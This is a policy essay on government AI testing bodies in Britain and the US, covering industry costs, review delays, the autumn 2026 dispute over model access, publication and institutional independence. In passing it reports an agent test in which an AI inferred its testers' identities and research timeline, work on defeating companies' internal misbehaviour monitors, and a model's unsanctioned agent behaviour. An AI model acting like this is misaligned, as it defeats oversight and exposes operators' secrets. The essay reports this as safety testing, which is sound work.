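Research of this kind hurts the industry mainly by competing with it for staff. Few people know how to test frontier models, and AI companies want to hire them too. In the four months to February 2024, the AI Security Institute hired 23 researchers and recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. Some of these people might otherwise have worked on commercial products. The loss is probably small, because the institute is tiny compared with the industry, and people who leave it take their knowledge of testing to their next employer.

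When the institute publishes a new way to break a model's safeguards, developers have to repair the weakness, and criminals may learn from the description. Withholding the method would help only until someone else found it.

In return, companies get tools and findings that they would otherwise have to pay for. In April 2024 the institute released Inspect, a free software framework for testing language models. Testers can use it to hold long exchanges with a model, give the model tools and have another model grade the answers. The institute has since added ready-made tests, a toolkit for isolating AI agents during tests, and a program that saves computing by ending a test once the results are precise enough. If 200 companies would each have spent three months of an engineer's time writing something similar, Inspect would have saved them 50 years of work in total, and each further user adds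 to the saving at almost no cost to the institute.

Small developers can also use the results. In October 2026 the institute reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, though further training by a user might undo it. Few start-ups that release such models could afford to run the experiment themselves.

British industry does not treat the institute as a burden. techUK, a trade association, asked for more money for the institute in its submission to the autumn 2026 Budget, and called the increase "a welcome win". It would be unlikely to lobby for a body that was slowing its members down, although most of those members do not build frontier models and so have little to lose from the tests.

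### Voluntary tests and the cost of delay

A developer that submits an unreleased model has to trust the testers with it. In April 2026 the institute reported on a test in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed environment on its research platform. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the research. The secrets were the institute's own, and it ran the test to find such weaknesses. A developer could still reasonably ask whether its secrets would be safer, especially after the later incident in the institute's cyber testing. The institute acknowledged on 1 October that its security still needed work.

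The developer gets a free second opinion from people who have also examined its competitors' models. The institute also tests the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use to watch for misbehaviour by their own AI, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from trying to defeat them. A company can fix a gap in its monitoring more cheaply if it learns of the gap before release than if it learns of it through a customer's legal claim.

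Before Trump signed the June order, companies fought over the delay that a review would cause. For a rough estimate of its effect, suppose that the length of task the best models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. This is plausible because the institute has reported that the figure for its cyber tasks doubles "every few months". Four months is about 122 days, so the length grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/122) in *d* days, or about 19% in 30 days. If the best model could do a ten-hour task when the review began, the best model 30 days later could do one of nearly 12 hours. After 90 days, it could do one of nearly 17 hours.

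The delay can also be compared with the lead over competitors. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap on its index of general ability was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lead on cyber abilities alone at six to seven months in October.

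| Length of review | Who proposed it | Growth in task length meanwhile | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 6.5-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Some companies, May 2026 | 8% | 11% | 7% |
| 30 days | The June order's limit | 19% | 25% | 15% |
| 60 days | Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, with its one extension | 41% | 49% | 30% |
| 90 days | The draft order of May 2026 | 67% | 74% | 45% |

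One review reduces the lead by less than the quarter shown in the table, because the developer's researchers keep building the next model while officials test the finished one. If every model goes through the same review, customers get each one 30 days late, but the delay does not grow from one model to the next. The review may also overlap with final checks the company would do anyway. If those take three weeks, a 30-day review that starts on the same day adds only nine days. Competitors that learn by studying a released model also have to wait.

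Some of the loss from delaying a release is real, though, because a company earns nothing from a model it is holding back and may need the money to train the next one. OpenAI can absorb a lost month, but a start-up with one product and six months of cash would use up a sixth of that cash. The same delay also does more harm as closed models' lead over open-weight models shrinks. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the performance on cyber tasks of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

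Whether a delay is worth its cost depends on what the test might prevent. Suppose reviews cost a country's AI industry £100 million a year and a serious AI disaster would cost the country £10 billion. The reviews pay for themselves if they lower the chance of a disaster in any year by at least one percentage point. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a government has to judge how dangerous the models are and how often tests find something the developer missed.

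### Binding rules and small firms

A binding rule costs about the same to understand whether a company is large or small. If lawyers and an audit cost £300,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a start-up with sales of £3 million and 0.003% for a company with sales of £10 billion. Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, gave this reason when he vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* quotes his objection to the burden on firms "that lack large legal compliance departments".

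Laws on frontier models usually exempt small developers. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, argues that the laws affect them anyway because they build their products on the largest models. Engine is right that a frontier developer could pass the cost of complying on in higher prices, or withdraw a feature that a start-up relies on. But a developer that spends billions on training would probably not raise its prices much to pay for an audit.

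Safety rules can also create business. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that Illinois has become the third American state to pass a frontier safety law, and the first of the three to require outside audits, which begin in 2028. An assurance industry could grow up to carry out these audits, as accountancy firms grew up around the duty to audit company accounts. OpenAI, which had opposed similar laws, endorsed the Illinois law.

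### What economists have measured

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses French labour law to estimate how regulation affects invention. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, and take on other duties. The study linked patents to tax records for 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007. The share of firms with patents rose with firm size, but dropped suddenly just below 50 employees.

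Other things could have caused that drop, so the economists also looked at what firms did when foreign demand for their products rose. Exporters generally patented about 1.1% more when their market grew by 10%. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, which suggests that they were avoiding growth that would take them past the threshold. The economists fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.7%, lowering annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

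The harm was confined to incremental patents. Firms near the threshold still pursued radical inventions, presumably because a big success would justify the extra duties. This is somewhat reassuring for frontier AI, where companies are betting on large advances. An AI law with a threshold could still have a similar effect on a developer just below it, such as one nearing the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion. But only a few companies are near that sum, whereas the French threshold affected firms throughout the economy. Voluntary testing gives a company no legal threshold to avoid. Aghion and colleagues also caution that they estimated the costs of the labour rules but not the benefits, such as job security.

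The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018, is closer to AI in subject. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman of venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019. After the law took effect, monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1% compared with deals in American ventures. The fall was 34% for early-stage deals and about 31% for ventures that depended heavily on data.

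This kind of comparison can exaggerate Europe's loss. If an investor moves a deal from Berlin to Boston, the European count falls by one and the American count rises by one, so the gap widens by two. Later work by three of the same economists and others separated investors by nationality. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), which summarises that work, reports that EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the US, while deals by EU investors showed no statistically significant fall. The effect weakened over time. Two of the researchers acknowledged support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a think tank. A revised version, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), puts more emphasis on Europe's loss of American lead investors and their help in judging and organising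 new companies.

The effect on apps was more visible. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law drove out about a third of them. Those apps together had only about 3.3% of the market, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022). The lasting damage came from the drop in new apps. Entry fell by 47%, and the number of new apps that went on to succeed fell by more than 40%. Of 650 German developers the researchers surveyed, one in 11 had decided not to launch an app that was already built.

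These results apply poorly to frontier testing, because GDPR covers almost any business that handles the personal data of people in the EU, while frontier tests involve a handful of very rich companies. They apply better to rules for the thousands of firms that use AI in their products. The app study suggests that a government that counted only the firms that closed would miss most of the harm from such rules, because nobody knows in advance which new product will succeed.

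There is little direct evidence on how AI rules affect innovation. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) compared patent applications before and after the EU's main technology laws. Core AI patents from the EU rose by 97.9% and American ones by 78.6%, so the study found no sign that the AI Act had suppressed invention. But it dated the Act's effect from 2021, when the Commission proposed it, and had only that year's patents to compare with earlier years. Lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024, so the comparison cannot show how its requirements affect the companies that must follow them. Patents also miss much of what frontier developers do, since these companies keep many of their methods secret.

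The same paper attributes only 1.7% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the US to stricter regulation, a figure statistically indistinguishable from zero. It attributes 51% to fragmented capital markets and 48% to the mix of industries. The shares overlap and add up to more than 100%. The paper measures regulation with a general index of product market rules, so the small figure is better evidence about Europe's old rules than about its new digital ones.

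*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, found mixed evidence on whether regulation slows innovation. One study of 61 countries linked GDPR to an 8% fall in profits among exposed firms, with a larger effect on small technology firms and no significant effect on large IT companies. The review found more consistent evidence that firms invest less when they cannot tell what the rules are. For example, the first company to seek American approval for a new kind of medical device waits about a third longer than those that follow, and the wait shortens when regulators publish objective guidance.

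Voluntary tests can be less predictable than binding rules, especially when the testing framework is secret, as Washington's is. A published rule with a fixed deadline might require more paperwork but still discourage less investment.

### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The EU's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, including recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, have a reach much like that of GDPR. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them. According to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, they will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into other products from 2 August 2028.

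The Commission had proposed the change on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says it was meant to reduce the burden on business and address acknowledged difficulties in applying the law. Competitiveness took priority here, since job applicants and borrowers will wait another 16 months for protection to give businesses more time and lower costs.

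The case for relief prevailed in only part of the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same law that granted the postponement also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement and added new bans. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the bans apply from 2 December 2026 and cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission's powers over the makers of the largest models took effect in August as planned. A legal briefing on Mondaq warns companies not to mistake the postponement for "a broad pause". Lawmakers gave relief to the many firms that build or use AI for particular purposes but kept the planned oversight of the few that make the most powerful models. This division is sensible if fixed costs burden small firms most.

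Some economists think that Europe misjudged its own interest. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (January 2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, argued that applying the Act would make Europe less dependent on American suppliers in the long run, provided that the EU also reformed its capital markets. It also warned that delay would weaken the "Brussels effect", by which other countries adopt EU rules as their own standard. The condition about capital markets is important, because a European start-up that meets every European rule will still lose to an American competitor if it cannot raise enough money to grow.

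The postponement also left firms that had already paid to prepare for August 2026 with no benefit from being early, and it gives them less reason to prepare early for December 2027.

### Testing one's own companies or someone else's

The United States tests the models of its own leading companies, so any delay affects the industry the administration wants to promote. Tests of foreign models can instead help that industry. In July 2026 the American centre and the AI Security Institute jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber abilities. An administration that judges testing by its effect on national leadership will therefore find it easier to support tests of Chinese models than tests that delay an American release.

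Britain is in a different position. The Indian Express described it in October 2026 as "not home to any major AI developers". Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. If the AI Security Institute's tests delay a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the delay mainly reduces American companies' sales, though British hospitals, banks and start-ups also wait longer for the model. A British rule requiring a long review could also lead developers to release their models elsewhere first.

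Britain has few frontier developers to protect, so it can treat testing as an industry in its own right. Its institute has an office in San Francisco and research agreements with other countries, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the BBC that Britain was well placed to help lead work on AI safety guidelines. Private companies could sell related services, such as checking a recruitment tool for an employer or an AI agent for a bank. A government scheme that buys research and development from British firms now covers AI assurance. The government also has a plan for a trusted assurance industry, but techUK points out that the plan has no dedicated money. Because techUK is due to help carry out the plan, it has an interest in making that point.

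Free public testing could also undercut the private testing companies that the government hopes to encourage, since a developer that can get expert tests for free has less reason to buy them. The conflict is manageable if the institute tests only for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models, where it has rare expertise and works with other parts of government, and leaves ordinary products to private testers.

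A larger weakness in the British plan is that the country's testers depend on foreign companies' models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was. If the institute could no longer examine the newest models, British testing expertise would lose much of its value within a few model generations.

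## Whether a government can see the models and publish what it finds

British testers depend on American companies for access to the models they examine, and in September 2026 this dependence became a practical problem. Around the same time, the US government kept its own access but published little of what its testing centre found. A testing body needs to see new models to have anything to report. If it can't publish its findings, they help only the officials and developers it talks to. Published findings also lose their value if readers suspect that a minister or a company softened them.

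### The access dispute of autumn 2026

On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had been one of "only a handful of organisations" to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic released the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, only to approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says AISI did not get the model, and that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards, so it was the kind of model the institute most needed to test.

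The Financial Times broke the story, and on 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, raised it at Prime Minister's Questions. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. His reply did not explain the missing model. His officials pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. In private they were more worried, and ITPro reports that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

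Anthropic gave no public reason. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of the Financial Times story, mentions an unconfirmed suspicion in Whitehall that the company was acting at Washington's request. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, then wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to The Indian Express, the letter said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. Since other countries were shut out too, it is unlikely that Anthropic was punishing the institute, which had recently published an account of Mythos 5's "unsanctioned agent behaviour".

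On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers new models until American officials had reviewed them. A Reuters report carried by CNA said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard. The timing was bad for Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week proposing that AISI take a leading role in AI safety.

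Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", but Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits the official's account only if American officials had finished with the model first. That is possible, since OpenAI had submitted it to them.

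Two days before the report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Once a model is on sale, AISI can use it like any other customer. But by then AISI has missed the weeks when the developer could have fixed problems before anyone was exposed to them, and it may also lack access to the version with reduced safeguards.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", a Google model. The Indian Express notes that he did not name the others and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

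| Model | Did AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos and Fable (June 2026) | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (early September) | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna (22 September) | Probably not; the White House asked the developers to wait |
| Gemini 4 Argon (autumn) | Under test by 12 October |

The request was reported withdrawn only 17 days after it was first reported, and the institute can probably make up most of the lost work. The public still cannot tell whether the institute has ever received Mythos 5.1. Ministers should worry more about how easily the tests were interrupted. Officials in Washington made the request without a new law or a published reason, and later dropped it in the same way.

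### What could make access secure

A British law is the obvious remedy. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies building the most powerful models, but more than a year later ministers had introduced no bill, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complains. According to UK Parliament, when an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. In September 2026 the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

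A legal duty would help most against a request like the one in September, because Anthropic could have told the White House that it had no choice. But the duty would not help against an American order. In June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If British law had then required Anthropic to give AISI's scientists access to them, the company would have had to break one country's law or the other's. It might have left the British market to avoid the conflict.

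The June order used export controls, which Congress designed for goods, software and technical information that cross a border. A frontier model usually stays on American computers while foreigners use it through the internet. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody has settled what counts as an export in that case. He also reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the ban on 26 June, writing that a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, no longer needed a licence to use Mythos 5. Britain could ask in advance for the same treatment, through a standing exemption for AISI. Washington would give up little by granting one, although a later secretary could cancel it.

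Without any new law, government departments could use procurement to press for access by refusing to buy from any developer that did not show AISI its models before release. The condition would have to cover all of a developer's models, because the one testers most need to see may be something like Mythos 5.1, which a ministry is unlikely to buy. The threat would also weaken over time, because a department that has built its services around one company's product will find it hard to stop buying from that company over a missed test.

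Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, has called for a multinational treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. Such a treaty could give national institutes the right to examine models, but it would need the agreement of a president who, according to Business Standard, dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

A narrower agreement between Britain and the United States has a precedent in their cooperation on nuclear weapons. Although British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs, Congress passed a law in 1946 that cut Britain off from American nuclear information. The two countries resumed cooperation under a treaty in 1958, after Soviet advances had alarmed Washington and Britain had more to offer, having tested its own hydrogen bomb.

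Britain's bargaining strength in AI is its testing. AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, and the two have already tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together. Under a reciprocal arrangement, AISI could examine American models at the same time as US officials and give those officials its results first. Both governments would learn more, and the developer would face one delay instead of two. The exchange would be lopsided because Britain has no frontier developer whose models it could offer in return. American officials might also ask AISI to delay or drop a report about an American company, so Britain would have to settle its right to publish before signing an agreement.

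Open-weight models are the only ones that no government can withhold after release. AISI can download them, strip out their safeguards and run them on its own computers, and so can anyone else. But the best of them have trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The institute can test them to find out what criminals are about to have, but this cannot help a closed developer fix a model before release. Britain also does not control the supply, since the companies that publish the strongest open models could stop.

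Of these options, a standing exemption from export controls, combined with an agreement on joint testing, deals most directly with what happened in 2026. A British statute would strengthen both by giving developers a reason to refuse informal pressure. None of them would guarantee access if the American government were determined to keep its companies' models in the United States.

### Directors and reports in Washington

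The American centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), has had the access that Britain feared losing. Its problems have been with leadership and publication. In April 2026 the White House asked its new director, Collin Burns, to resign days after he took over. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with the company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months.

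The same report says that in June, about a week after Trump signed his order on testing frontier models, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. The White House also had the centre take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies. OpenAI defended the centre in talks with officials, which is some evidence that developers did not see its public reports as a great burden.

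The centre still published some findings. In July it and AISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But in a letter to Lutnick dated 13 August, Congressman Ro Khanna said the centre had stopped publishing what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The administration had told the centre in its AI Action Plan to publish such findings "as appropriate". White House officials seem more likely to have wanted control over everything the centre said than only to spare American companies embarrassment, since the latter would have given them no reason to hold back findings about Chinese companies.

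Khanna, a Democrat, gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify the removals and the blocked reports. His letter describes Fall's departure as a resignation in one place and as an ouster in another, where it cites press reports, which suggests that he was unsure what had happened. The agencies had by then finished the framework for testing models under the June order, but CBS News reported on 10 September that they still had not published it.

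In October the administration planned to transfer three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to a report in The Information relayed by CNA. Lutnick had apparently invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns left. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that staff had recently been told informally to report to a White House office.

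Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others think the link could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, the AP reported. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. That is plausible, because a small centre without a permanent director may struggle to get its warnings to anyone who can act on them.

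Both sides could be right, because the centre may gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to tell the public what it knows. Whether it publishes a damaging finding about an American model will be a better sign than its reporting line. By the time of the AP report, it had not resumed publishing its safety research. The informality is also a problem, because if the centre answers to NIST on paper but to the White House in practice, a congressional committee that wants to know who stopped a report will have trouble finding the right person to ask.

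### What a testing body has reason to keep secret

Some of what testers know would be dangerous to publish. To judge whether a model's advice on making a pathogen would work, an examiner has to know the right answer, and an answer key would be a set of instructions. The British government used the need for such knowledge to justify founding its institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because these "require access to very sensitive knowledge". A published test also loses its value once developers can train their models on it, and a report on an unrepaired flaw is useful to an attacker.

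Companies also have secrets to protect. A developer that expected the government to publish findings about its unreleased model would be reluctant to hand the model over, and under a voluntary system it could refuse.

These reasons justify withholding test questions, methods and unrepaired flaws, but not the fact that a test took place, the general kind of danger it looked for, or whether the developer fixed what the testers found. Many computer security researchers have long handled a similar problem by telling a company about a flaw in private, giving it a fixed period to make repairs, often 90 days, and then publishing. An AI institute could do the same, and keep an annex for readers with security clearance, such as Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

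Selective publication is harder to deal with than secrecy because readers cannot see it. Suppose a centre tests ten models and finds serious faults in three. If officials release only the other seven reports, each can be accurate, yet anyone who reads them all will believe that every model passed. Drug trials had the same problem, and since 2007 American law has required companies to register most trials when they begin and post the results later. For each test, a similar register of AI evaluations would need to list only the developer, the date, the subject and eventually the outcome. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and a register would at least let outsiders count the ones they have not seen.

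Britain has no such register, but it publishes more. When AISI issued its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, the UK government promised to make it a regular publication and said it was "not intended to make policy recommendations". That limit probably makes the reports easier to publish, because ministers can accept an alarming measurement without having to respond to demands for a new law.

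### The nuclear and aviation precedents

A ministry that promotes AI has a reason to dislike bad news about AI. The United States has twice taken safety work away from an agency, or changed the agency's duties, because the agency was also supposed to promote the industry it oversaw.

A 1954 act required the Atomic Energy Commission both to develop civilian nuclear power and to regulate it. In 1957 the commission published a study estimating that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. Scientists revised the study in the mid-1960s, when utilities were planning much larger reactors, and their estimates went as high as 45,000 deaths. The commission did not publish the revision, and released the papers only in 1973, under pressure from critics who were ready to sue for them.

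Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and split its work between a new energy research agency and a new safety agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress gave the safety agency its own research office so that it would not have to rely on research from those promoting nuclear power. But many of its staff had come from the old commission. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional outlook still affected how the safety agency worked.

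The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had two duties, to keep flying safe and to encourage civil aviation. On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The transportation secretary assured the public that the airline was safe, although FAA staff had recommended in February that the agency consider recertifying it. That autumn, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation.

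The FAA still depended on the industry. It had too few experts to check every part of a new aircraft, so it let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional inquiry faulted both Boeing and the FAA's oversight.

Both agencies could approve or forbid a product. AISI can do neither, so it cannot approve a dangerous model, and the pressure it faces is closer to the one that kept the nuclear accident study unpublished. The National Transportation Safety Board is a closer match in its powers, because it investigates accidents and can only make recommendations. It was originally attached to the Department of Transportation, but Congress made it fully independent in 1974 because its investigations might have to criticise the department.

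### AISI's ministry and the developers' money

AISI spent its early years in the science and technology department, which also promoted AI. Burnham abolished that department when he took office in July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, he moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for AI adoption across the public sector. The institute's website still named the old department at the end of November. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is supposed to promote growth through AI.

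So the institute moved from one ministry that promotes AI to another. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Narayan holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new business department, and that the two departments share control of the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. The minister who speaks for the testers is therefore also responsible for the industry. The conflict has changed a little, because the Cabinet Office is now a large user of AI as well as a promoter. If AISI found that criminals could take over an AI agent used by civil servants, it would have to report this to the ministry encouraging its use.

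In August 2025 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser, with a brief to help "unlock the benefits" of AI, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She divided her time between Downing Street and the institute. Her role has since narrowed, at least in title. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Testing is easier to combine with advice on security than with advice on growth.

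The institute's record is better than its position would suggest. It has published alarming results about OpenAI's most powerful model and disclosed an incident in its own testing. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, publicly criticised the July reorganisation, warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. But most of its bad news has concerned American companies. Nobody knows what would happen to a finding that embarrassed the government, such as a fault in a system a minister had just bought.

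Gifts from developers create a second conflict of interest. OpenAI and Microsoft support AISI's Alignment Project, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to the government's planned biosecurity laboratory. These gifts don't fund AISI's evaluations, but they can still affect them if a minister worries that a harsh report will end the support. The credits are a particular concern because scientists will build their work around specific models.

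Who can stop the money matters more than where it comes from, as the nuclear regulator's funding shows. The regulator recovers most of its budget through compulsory fees from the companies it oversees, so a power company cannot cancel them after a bad inspection. Britain could charge frontier developers a similar levy, though it would need a law. Until then, the government could publish the terms of every gift, keep evaluators out of negotiations over gifts, and set aside enough public money to continue the work if a developer withdrew. MPs have already begun to ask about outside interests. The science committee's September letter also raised the lobbying role of the chair of ARIA, another government research agency.

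If a government stopped accepting gifts from AI developers, a levy could replace the money, but the government would still depend on the developers' engineers for their knowledge of the models. The same kind of dependence persisted at the FAA after reform.

### What closeness can bring

Defenders of the present arrangement can point to late November, when AISI got the prime minister to act on its advice within a day, which few independent bodies manage. On the 29th, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned Andy Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human involvement. They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable models, according to The Straits Times. The next day Burnham read from the letter to senior MPs and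 announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

Being part of government also gives AISI access to data. It works with the intelligence services' cyber security experts, who know which attacks are under way, and its scientists can use classified information about weapons. Ministers can put pressure on a company that stops cooperating. When the US government asked developers in September to withhold their models, the British government had the standing to raise the matter with the White House, while a university laboratory or a charity would have had to wait.

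Still, the letter reached the public because Burnham wanted it to. He was seeking an international agreement on AI, and the warning helped his case. A prime minister with different plans could have kept the letter private.

The institute's closeness to ministers has not made it more responsive to Parliament. Byrne's committee asked in July to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI and the workforce but got no confirmation until September, and the date the institute then offered fell in a recess. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," wrote Byrne (2026) in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*. The institute had changed ministries that summer and was dealing with a series of incidents, so overwork may explain the delay. But an independent body protected by Parliament would probably have replied sooner.

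Britain already has an organisation with both access to government data and the freedom to publish. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which Parliament gave a legal basis in 2011, forecasts the economy and the public finances. Its staff work with Treasury officials and have a legal right to government information, but they decide what goes into their forecasts, and chancellors regularly dislike the results. The chancellor cannot dismiss its leaders without the consent of a committee of MPs.

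A short act could give AISI a right to see what the government knows, a duty to publish with narrow exceptions for security, and a director whom no minister could remove alone. The institute could stay near the Cabinet Office, where people pay attention to what it writes. American law gives CAISI none of these protections, which is partly why the White House could remove one director in days and stop the centre's reports with an instruction. AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI, and it publishes freely because ministers have so far let it.

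## Which risks a state programme must study and how it measures them

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, gives three reasons for choosing a subject: the harm could be severe and widespread or threaten national security, the most advanced AI makes the harm worse, and a government-backed body is well placed to reduce it. AISI chose six subjects. The table lists questions that a minister might ask about each.

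| Domain | What a government needs to know | How AISI tries to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | How much of an attack can AI carry out, and how skilled must the person directing it be? | Puzzles, mock networks, probing by human experts |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Could AI enable an untrained person to do dangerous laboratory work? | Question sets, written laboratory instructions, trials with novices |
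| Loss of human control | Could an AI system get round its overseers, and would it try? | Tests of the abilities it would need, reviews of how it behaves |
| Influence on people | Can AI change what people believe or do more than a person could? | Randomised conversations |
| Criminal misuse | Does AI help criminals more than a web search does? | Banks of criminal requests, exercises with crime experts |
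| Wide use | Where does society come to depend on AI, and what happens if it fails? | Surveys, usage data, interviews |

The agenda gives no details of the chemical and biological work because of its sensitivity, but AISI has since published some results.

### How testers build an evaluation

AISI has described its cyber tests most fully. One of them, a mock company network called The Last Ones, shows the steps in an evaluation.

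Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and where AI could help them. AISI works on threat models with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. In The Last Ones, an intruder already has a foothold in a company's network and wants to steal data from a protected internal database.

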